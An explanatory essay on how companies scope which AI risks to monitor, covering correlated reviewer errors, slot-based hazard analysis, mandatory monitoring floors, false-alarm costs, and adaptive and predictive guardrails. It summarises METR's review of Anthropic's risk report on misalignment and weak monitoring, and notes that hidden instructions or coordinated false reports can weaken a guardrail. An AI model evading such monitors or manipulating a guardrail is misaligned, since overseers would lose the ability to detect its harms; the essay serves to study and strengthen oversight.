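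A less careful reviewer can be more useful if they miss different risks. Suppose an employee misses 40% of the risks, twice as many as the second AI, but independently of the first AI. The chance that both the employee and the first AI miss a risk is 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08, so the merged list omits only 0.8 risks on average. This advantage disappears once the correlation between the employee's misses and the first AI's exceeds about 0.2, which could easily happen if the employee reads the AI's list first.

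The true correlation for risk lists is unknown, but studies of other tasks suggest it is well above zero. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' answers on three datasets, the largest covering 349 models. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer. Models with shared characteristics agreed more often, but so did more accurate models.

Choosing a second AI from another company doesn't guarantee independence either. Two models in the comparison, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. These models are now old, but a company still can't tell from two products' names whether they make the same mistakes.

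If better models are also more alike, adding a second one will help less. Suppose two improved models each miss 10% of relevant risks, with a correlation of 0.8 between their misses. Out of every ten relevant risks, one model alone misses 1.0 on average, and the two together miss about 0.8. The company's list is still more complete than it was with the weaker pair, but the second model now recovers only about 0.2 risks in ten, down from 0.8.

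Agreement on wrong answers is an imperfect measure of shared omissions. Two models can both get a multiple-choice question wrong but choose different answers. A risk is either on the list or not, so the relevant measure is how often both models omit the same risk. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports a count of shared errors in a distant field. Four models answered yes-or-no questions about ten features of 300 writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172 items.

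There were at most 3,000 items, so the models failed together on at least 5.7% of them. If their errors were independent, the models would have to be wrong about half the time on average, no better than guessing, to produce that many joint failures. A shared gap in what they had read more likely explains this, although mistakes in the answer key would have the same effect.

Asking each model several times may not reveal the problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, each usually gave it with high confidence. The sample is very small, and at least one comparison was not statistically significant. But the paper's warning would apply to a company that treats agreement between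 two suppliers' models as proof that its list is complete.

In ThreatForest's evaluation, three LLM raters score each threat, with different instructions about what to criticise, and a fourth can lower their scores but not raise them. To check the results, Leo and colleagues had a model from a different family score a sample of 56 items without seeing the earlier scores. On a five-point scale, the new scores were within one point of the old ones 97.6% of the time, which is a lenient standard for agreement. The scores matched exactly only about half the time.

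The raters also assessed completeness, so they checked for missing threats as well as errors in what the tool had written. But if neither the raters nor the second model identifies a threat, they can all mark the list as complete without it. Leo and colleagues acknowledge that their checks would miss blind spots shared by both model families. They rely on human experts as the final safeguard, and those experts still face the difficulties of approving an AI's list.

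### Reviewers with different interests

Human reviewers may disagree because they have different roles. A support team's manager might accept slightly slower replies to customers who write in a second language, while those customers might call the delays discrimination. If only the manager reviews the AI's list of risks to monitor, the delays may stay off it even though the manager knows about them.

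In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) used IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus to explore such disagreements. They studied three systems: one that decides whether a patient needs surgery, one that drives a car, and one that blocks suspicious bank transactions. GPT-4o proposed nine kinds of stakeholder for each, such as surgeons, patients and nurses for the surgery system. The researchers then wrote a short description of the system from each stakeholder's position, reworded it in six ways, and had an LLM list the risks.

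The researchers counted a risk as disputed if it applied to at least one stakeholder but not to another. By this definition, stakeholders disputed 20 of the 30 risks for fraud detection, 14 of the 25 for the car, and 10 of the 47 for the medical system. To illustrate such a dispute, they describe one stakeholder who sees no risk as long as a person reviews every decision, and another who still sees a risk.

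The stakeholders were simulated, and the method makes disagreement likely. If nine stakeholders each rejected a risk 10% of the time at random, at least two of them would differ on about 61% of risks. The rule for accepting a risk adds noise, because a stakeholder's list included only risks that the LLM returned for every wording that produced any risks. With six wordings, a risk with a 90% chance of appearing each time would make the list only 53% of the time.

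The same rule could also hide disagreement, because Yadav and colleagues counted an unstable risk as undisputed if it dropped off every stakeholder's list. The low figure for the medical system may therefore partly reflect risks that the LLM named inconsistently, rather than agreement about what matters to patients and surgeons.

For one of the nine fraud-detection stakeholders, the LLM returned no risks under any wording, and the researchers left that stakeholder out of the results. A company that described its system from that stakeholder's position would have received an empty list. This is better evidence of how sensitive the tool is to the description than of what people think. People do disagree about such matters, as the experts who checked LITMUS's evidence did, but a company would have to ask its own staff and customers to find out which risks they dispute.

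### Reviewers with more evidence

An outside reviewer can also help by seeing facts that others have not. An example is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the danger from the company's own models. One section considers whether the models could cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. In it, Anthropic claims that its threat modelling is sufficient. The section ends with several assessments, including a review by Claude, the company's own AI.

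METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section from outside. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the internal version, which contains material Anthropic removed before publication. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the limits of the models' abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

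Some of the examples withheld from the public led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A reader of the public version could have checked every step of the argument and still been too confident in the monitoring. Someone who reviews the complaints chatbot's risks from its description alone is in a similar position. With access to past complaints, they could see how many customers write in a second language and whether those customers receive smaller refunds.

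The reviewers saw the internal report but not the records behind it. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or stop its publication but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

Anthropic gave METR much more evidence for a second review, including a private version of the report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold that Anthropic uses as an early warning. Anthropic could redact only non-public information from this review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended on what was removed. Because the two reviews cover different sections of the report, comparing them cannot show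 how much the additional evidence changed METR's conclusions.

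## Which designs make omissions rarer or easier to see?

When an AI writes an open-ended list of risks, it can stop at any point, and a reader can't tell which other risks it considered. One remedy is to have ordinary software create a blank entry for every possibility and require the AI to fill in each one.

### A slot for every possibility

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool of this kind for STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method that safety engineers use on systems such as aircraft and medical pumps. STPA is based on the observation that complex systems often cause accidents because their parts interact badly, even though every part works as designed. An engineer first lists the losses to avoid, such as an injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. The engineer then lists the system's controllers, which are the people,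 programs or devices that give commands, and the control actions each can take.

For every control action, the engineer considers four types of failure. The controller might fail to act when it should, act when that is dangerous, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or carry on too long. A failure that could lead to a hazard is an unsafe control action, and the engineer writes a constraint to prevent it. For example, one of the complaints chatbot's control actions is to issue a refund. The chatbot might refuse a refund that the company owes, pay a fraudster, pay before anyone has checked the claim, or stop halfway through a series of payments.

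In the tool, an LLM proposes the losses, hazards, controllers and control actions in free text. The code creates four slots for each control action, one for each type of failure. For each slot, the LLM must either describe an unsafe control action or mark the slot as not applicable and give a reason. This prevents the LLM from skipping a type of failure and leaves a record of what the LLM ruled out.

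The number of slots still depends on the LLM. Tetteh and colleagues used the tool with models from five companies to analyse a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. Repeated runs of four of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4, gave similar counts, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

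Another test suggests where the gap comes from. When the models analysed the tool itself, GPT-4o produced 48 entries and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 248. Both numbers are multiples of four, and both models wrote fewer constraints than entries, so the counts probably include slots marked as not applicable. If so, with four slots for each control action, GPT-4o identified 12 control actions and Claude Sonnet 4 identified 62 from the same description. Some of the extra 50 may only divide the same actions more finely, but any control action that GPT-4o missed had no slots.

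The slots are therefore complete only for the system as the model describes it. If the model doesn't list "decide the size of a refund" as one of the chatbot's control actions, no slot will prompt it to consider unequal refunds.

A stronger model may omit less. Tetteh and colleagues searched the analyses of the tool for 21 principles of good hazard analysis and eight for governing an AI tool, such as keeping a log of every call to a model. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini together covered 12 of the hazard analysis principles and three of the governance principles, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 covered 18 and all eight.

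This comparison may overstate the advantage of the stronger pair, because the researchers searched for keywords, which are more likely to turn up in a longer analysis. When they expanded the tool's description from 227 to 490 words without adding any components, coverage of the eight governance principles rose from three to eight. Both pairs also had all 29 principles in their instructions, so neither had to discover them. But the models weren't simply copying the eight governance principles, because the same instructions produced almost no matches in analyses of a car's brakes.

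In an earlier run, coverage of those eight principles jumped to the maximum once the instructions contained all eight. The jump disappeared when the researchers fixed the settings that control randomness. In the new run, the weaker pair covered six of the eight with no principles in its instructions and three with all of them. Over three repeats, the averages were 4.7 and 3.0, and Tetteh and colleagues attribute most of the variation to noise. A company that gets a longer list of risks after changing its instructions could easily mistake noise for an effect of the change.

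No safety engineers independently scored the analyses, so the number of real hazards that the tool missed is unknown. Computing for all the experiments together cost tens of dollars. The larger burden is the time it takes someone to read up to 248 entries about one system.

### Rules written in advance

A company can write down in advance when each risk applies, so that it doesn't rely on the model's view of the risks. Siemens assesses its AI projects with 33 yes-or-no questions and 63 rules that connect the answers to hazards. One rule flags restrictions on automated decisions if a system processes personal data and runs fully autonomously. Experts apply the rules by hand, which is slow, and different experts can reach different results.

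In *Automating AI Risk Profiling with LLM-Engineered OWL Axioms and Reasoning*, Goyal, Kamath and Shyam Sunder had an LLM translate these rules into formal logic. A reasoner, a program that works out what follows from a set of facts and rules, then infers which of 63 hazard categories apply to a project. It takes less than a second, and the same answers always produce the same list. The final selection therefore can't skip a rule or vary with the wording of a prompt. Anyone who questions a hazard on the list can trace it to a particular rule and answer.

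But the LLM can now cause omissions earlier, while it helps to write the rules. Every rule it translated needed at least one correction, though the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. Goyal and colleagues sorted the defects into five types, four of which were not visible in the written code.

One of the four errors stopped rules from working without any warning. The LLM had labelled a project's output with a general term when the rules required a specific one, such as "text" or "audio". The rules therefore never applied, and the reasoner correctly reported that no hazard followed from them. The result would have been the same for a project without the hazard, so the researchers could detect the error only because they knew which hazards a test project should have.

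They validated 50 rules on two projects, an invented human-resources chatbot that triggered 42 hazards and a real voice assistant that triggered 11. On 15 representative rules, the reasoner's results matched the experts' assessment exactly. Two projects are a very small test, and a match shows only that the software applies the rules as the experts would. If Siemens has no rule for a hazard, the list will omit it every time. It will also omit a hazard if an employee wrongly answers "no" to the relevant question or leaves it blank, because a rule applies only to facts that someone has entered.

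The main drawback is that experts have to spend time writing the rules and revising them as new risks emerge. Some risks, such as unfair discrimination, are also hard to reduce to a rule.

### A recorded verdict for every category

A company without a rulebook can still prevent the AI from skipping categories by fixing the catalogue in advance and asking for a verdict on each of the 24 MIT categories. For each verdict, the AI gives a reason and cites the fact in the use-case description that supports it. The word-list experiments support this approach, and suggest asking about each category separately if the model doesn't use reasoning. If the AI wrongly excludes a risk, reviewers also have a written reason to dispute.

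The AI also needs an option other than "relevant" and "not relevant". If the description doesn't mention which languages customers use, the useful verdict is "not stated in the description", because the company then knows what to find out. A technical failure needs its own label too. In one of the STPA tests, DeepSeek-V3's replies for eight slots broke off partway, and the tool recorded those slots as not applicable. Anyone who checks the tool's records can see what happened, but someone who read only the verdicts could mistake a broken reply for a judgement.

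A fixed set of categories also makes it easier to compare two models' answers, because verdicts on the same 24 categories don't need to be matched up first. Tetteh and colleagues found that their tool at first reported total disagreement between models that had only given the same controllers different names. They switched to matching entries by shared words, but a looser method based on meaning still found more matches, by 43 to 61 percentage points.

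The extra work is again mostly reading. A company with two hundred uses of AI would have 4,800 verdicts to check. It could concentrate on exclusions where a mistake would cause severe harm, or where two models disagree. A record doesn't guarantee a good judgement, since a model can give a plausible reason for a wrong verdict.

### A mandatory floor

Some risks may be serious enough that a company shouldn't let an AI exclude them at all. A mandatory floor is a set of risk categories that the company always monitors, whatever the AI selects. Let *F* be the floor. The company then monitors *S* ∪ *F*, and its recall is:

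recall = |(*S* ∪ *F*) ∩ *R*| / |*R*|

A floor can't lower recall, but it raises recall only if it contains a relevant category that the AI left out. The AI's list for the complaints chatbot had privacy loss, false statements, abusive language and copyright infringement, so its recall was 3/5. A floor of privacy loss, unfair discrimination and prompt injection would raise recall to 5/5 and precision from 3/4 to 5/6. A floor of privacy loss, false statements and abusive language would change nothing. Well-known risks are often the ones an AI would have listed anyway, though companies may be tempted to fill the floor with them.

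A floor also protects its categories against the other problems in this step. If ordinary code adds unfair discrimination to the list of monitored risks after the AI has made its choices, a reworded request, a hidden instruction or a persuasive deployer can't get the AI to leave it out. That protection is lost if the floor is only an instruction in the AI's prompt, because the AI may not follow it. A deployer could also keep a category on the list but give it a detector that hardly ever raises an alarm.

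Someone outside the company can set the floor, which makes it harder for a deployer to shorten. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set one for developers whose models could cause harm on the scale of a whole society. The European Union's code is voluntary, but developers who sign it commit to its terms. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must always assess four risks:

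- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- loss of control over a model;
- offensive cyber operations;
- harmful manipulation.

The code combines this floor with an open search, in which signatories must compile a list of other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must consider past incidents, near misses and what they learn from monitoring the model in use. The search is necessary because a floor can't include risks that its drafters did not foresee.

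The code's four mandatory risks include none of the five that matter for the complaints chatbot. Privacy and non-discrimination appear only as examples for the open search. This gap is reasonable because the code covers powerful general-purpose models, not individual customer-service products, but it means a company can't assume that a minimum list written for one purpose suits another. The code also requires signatories to assess the four risks, which is different from running a detector for each.

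None of these studies measures how many omissions a floor prevents in practice. The formula guarantees that a floor never lowers recall, but the gain depends on which risks the AI tends to miss. A floor also adds detectors and false alarms wherever a mandatory category turns out to be irrelevant.

### What it would cost to monitor everything

If a floor never lowers recall, a company might consider putting all 24 MIT categories in it so that the AI couldn't omit any of them. The main objection is that every detector sometimes raises false alarms.

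Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) provide a plausible false-alarm rate in *AdaGuard*. They tested an eight-billion-parameter detector on 500 records of acceptable behaviour, and its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged 16 of them, or 3.2%.

Suppose that eight of the 24 categories are relevant to a chatbot that has 1,000 harmless conversations a day. Each category has its own detector with a false-alarm rate *f*, and the detectors make mistakes independently. With *k* detectors, the share of harmless conversations that at least one of them flags is:

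1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

The number of harmless conversations flagged each day would be:

| False-alarm rate per detector | Eight detectors | 24 detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 229 | 542 |
| 1% | 77 | 214 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 24 |

If an employee needs two minutes to check each flagged conversation, checking the flags in the first row takes about 7.6 hours a day with eight detectors and 18 hours with 24. The extra checks turn up no real problems, because the 16 added categories are irrelevant. People who dismiss hundreds of false alarms a day may also start to dismiss real ones.

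The quality of the detectors matters as much as their number. Twenty-four detectors with a false-alarm rate of 1% each would flag slightly fewer conversations than eight with a rate of 3.2% each. A company that improves its detectors can therefore rely less on the AI's selection.

The 3.2% is only a rough guide. It applies to a detector that checked each record against a whole set of rules, so a detector for a single category might do better. But the same model's scores on a second test imply that it wrongly flagged 59 of 276 acceptable conversations, or 21%. Real detectors also tend to flag the same odd conversations, so staff would have fewer to check. Some MIT categories, such as power centralisation, would hardly ever show up in a conversation, so detectors for them would be of little use.

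A less demanding option is to run the 16 unselected detectors on a random 5% of conversations. At a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, this adds about 16 flagged conversations a day to the original 229. Suppose the AI wrongly excluded one of those categories, its harm occurs in 20 conversations a day, and its detector catches 80% of cases. The chance of at least one correct alarm is about 56% on the first day and 98% within five days. The sample would miss most of the harm, but it could reveal the omission if the employee checking the alarms recognises a real one.

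### A detector for harms that nobody listed

A company that used all 24 categories would still have no detector for a risk missing from the catalogue. A general detector might help if it can detect harms outside a fixed set.

Detectors with fixed categories do badly on a company's own rules. Feng and colleagues gave two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard a set of rules as context, but the models still judged by their built-in categories. They caught 26% to 27% of violations in one test and about 2% in another. The largest version of AdaGuard, which Feng and colleagues trained to apply whatever rules it receives, caught 82% and 75% on the same tests. It was right 88% of the time when it had between 51 and 100 rules to apply. A single detector could therefore check a conversation against many categories at once, along with the company's own definition of unfair discrimination.

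The first test favours AdaGuard, because Feng and colleagues built the test in the same way as AdaGuard's training data. Without such training, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the violations in that test, but its scores imply that it also flagged about 42% of the acceptable records. A company that used it to watch for everything would have to pay for a lot of checking.

AdaGuard can apply different rules, but someone still has to write them. A company could cover unlisted harms by adding a rule such as "flag any reply that may harm a customer in a way the other rules do not cover". Feng and colleagues did not test a rule like this. It would probably cause more false alarms than a specific rule, and the model would again have to decide what counts as harm.

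Detectors that read one conversation at a time can't reliably find unequal refunds either. A £20 offer looks acceptable until someone sees that other customers received £50 for the same complaint. To find the difference, the company would need a different kind of monitoring that compares refunds across groups of customers.

### Testing the AI with planted risks

A company can measure how often its scoping tool misses risks by planting known ones, as researchers do when they test auditing agents. Experts write descriptions of deployments and agree on the relevant risks, then the company counts how many of those risks the AI selects. The test reveals omissions before the AI sets the scope for a real product.

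Tetteh and colleagues tested their tool in a similar way with 20 requests, each designed to provoke a particular mistake, such as inventing a safety standard or leaving out one of the four types of failure. Without guiding principles, 10% of the answers were fully safe. Adding the 21 principles of good hazard analysis to the instructions raised the share to 80%. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. Specific instructions about what an answer must contain therefore seem more useful than a request to be careful. The researchers wrote the principles, the requests and the scoring guide themselves, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to other requests.

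A small number of planted risks can't show that a tool is reliable. If the AI finds all *n* of them, the upper 95% confidence limit for its miss rate is:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The limit is about 14% for 20 planted risks and about 3% for 100. If each deployment had eight relevant categories and misses were independent, a 3% miss rate would still leave more than a fifth of lists incomplete.

Pairs of descriptions can test whether the AI responds to the right things. One pair might differ only in a sentence saying that many customers write in a second language, which should make the AI add unfair discrimination to its list of risks. Another pair might differ only in wording, so the list should not change. Feng and colleagues built their training data on this principle, changing either the rules or the agent's behaviour and keeping the other fixed.

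The tests require expert time, and the company has to repeat them whenever it changes the model or the instructions. It also has to keep the test descriptions out of the worked examples it gives the AI. Experts can plant only risks they know about, and they may describe them more clearly than a busy employee would, so the miss rate could be higher in real use than in the tests.

### Repeating the scoping step

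A list of risks to monitor can be correct at launch and become incomplete later, for example if a company lets its complaints chatbot issue refunds that an employee used to approve.

The EU's code (Samwald and colleagues) requires developers to repeat the full risk assessment, including the search for risks, when they have reason to think that their earlier justification no longer holds. Examples include access to additional tools, a material change in how people use the model, and a serious incident or near miss involving the same model or a similar one. If a developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

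The code also tells developers to look for incidents outside their own monitoring, in media and police reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. If the complaints chatbot has no detector for discrimination, the first sign of the problem might be a newspaper article about another company's chatbot.

Some changes, such as staff checking fewer and fewer replies, are too gradual to trigger anything, so a fixed deadline helps. Developers under the code must generally update their report on each of their most capable models at least every six months. There are exceptions, for example when neither the model's abilities nor the tools it can use have changed.

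No one has measured how many omissions this would catch. Repeating the step could also create omissions, because models' verdicts can change between runs for no good reason, and a second run may drop a category that the first correctly included. To guard against this, a company could add new categories automatically but require a person to approve each removal. The list would then tend to grow, along with the number of false alarms, until someone reviews it.

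### Learning from mistakes during use

Repeating the whole step takes time, so some researchers have tried to make guardrails adapt as people use them. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that learns from users' reports of its mistakes. The underlying model stays the same, but another LLM periodically turns the reports into general rules, such as one that allows people to share public information. LiSA adds narrower rules where similar cases need different answers.

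LiSA applies a general rule only when it has enough evidence for it. If *s* cases have supported the rule and *c* have contradicted it, LiSA represents the rule's accuracy with a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*) distribution and uses a low percentile of that distribution as its confidence. At the fifth percentile, a rule with one supporting case has a confidence of 0.22 and a rule with ten has 0.76, if neither has been contradicted. LiSA can therefore use the second rule and hold back the first.

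Kim and colleagues simulated deployments with three collections of cases about privacy and harmful actions by AI agents. The guardrail's average F1 score rose from 0.818 to 0.962. When they reversed 20% of the reported labels at random, the score still reached 0.917. AGrail, the guardrail that writes its own safety checks, improved only to 0.857 with correct labels and 0.832 with 20% of them reversed.

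These are large gains, but LiSA learns only from failures that someone reports. In the simulation, it received feedback on the cases it had got wrong. Real users can report only the mistakes they notice, and a customer who receives a smaller refund usually doesn't know what others received. People who want a weaker guardrail could also coordinate misleading reports, which may do more damage than random errors. And the guardrail can learn from a mistake only after it has happened.

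### Predicting harm before it happens

A predictive guardrail uses a model to forecast the consequences of an AI agent's next action, which might reveal a harm that would appear only several steps later. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested such guardrails with four models on office-style computer tasks and simulated household tasks. In one version, the agent could ask for a forecast but was free to ignore it. In another, the guardrail blocked actions with dangerous forecasts until the agent proposed something else.

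On the computer tasks, blocking raised all four models' scores for following safety rules by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100, but three of the four completed less of their work. On the household tasks, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini 3.7 Flash but fell for the other three models. Blocking used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) on the computer tasks and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks. Optional forecasts had small and inconsistent effects.

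The forecasts were unreliable. Most actions were harmless, so a model could have high overall accuracy and still miss many of the dangerous ones. Several models missed more risks when predicting further ahead, where a predictive guardrail is supposed to be most useful.

Zhao and colleagues then replaced the forecasts with false ones. When they completely reversed the forecasts for one model, its safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1, but its task-completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that does very little breaks few rules, so a high safety score doesn't show that a guardrail has correctly identified the danger.

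Prediction also depends on an earlier choice about which harms to monitor. In these tests, the forecasting model judged actions against safety rules it had been given, so it could look further ahead for the harms those rules covered. If the rules for the complaints chatbot don't mention unequal refunds, the guardrail has no instruction to forecast them.
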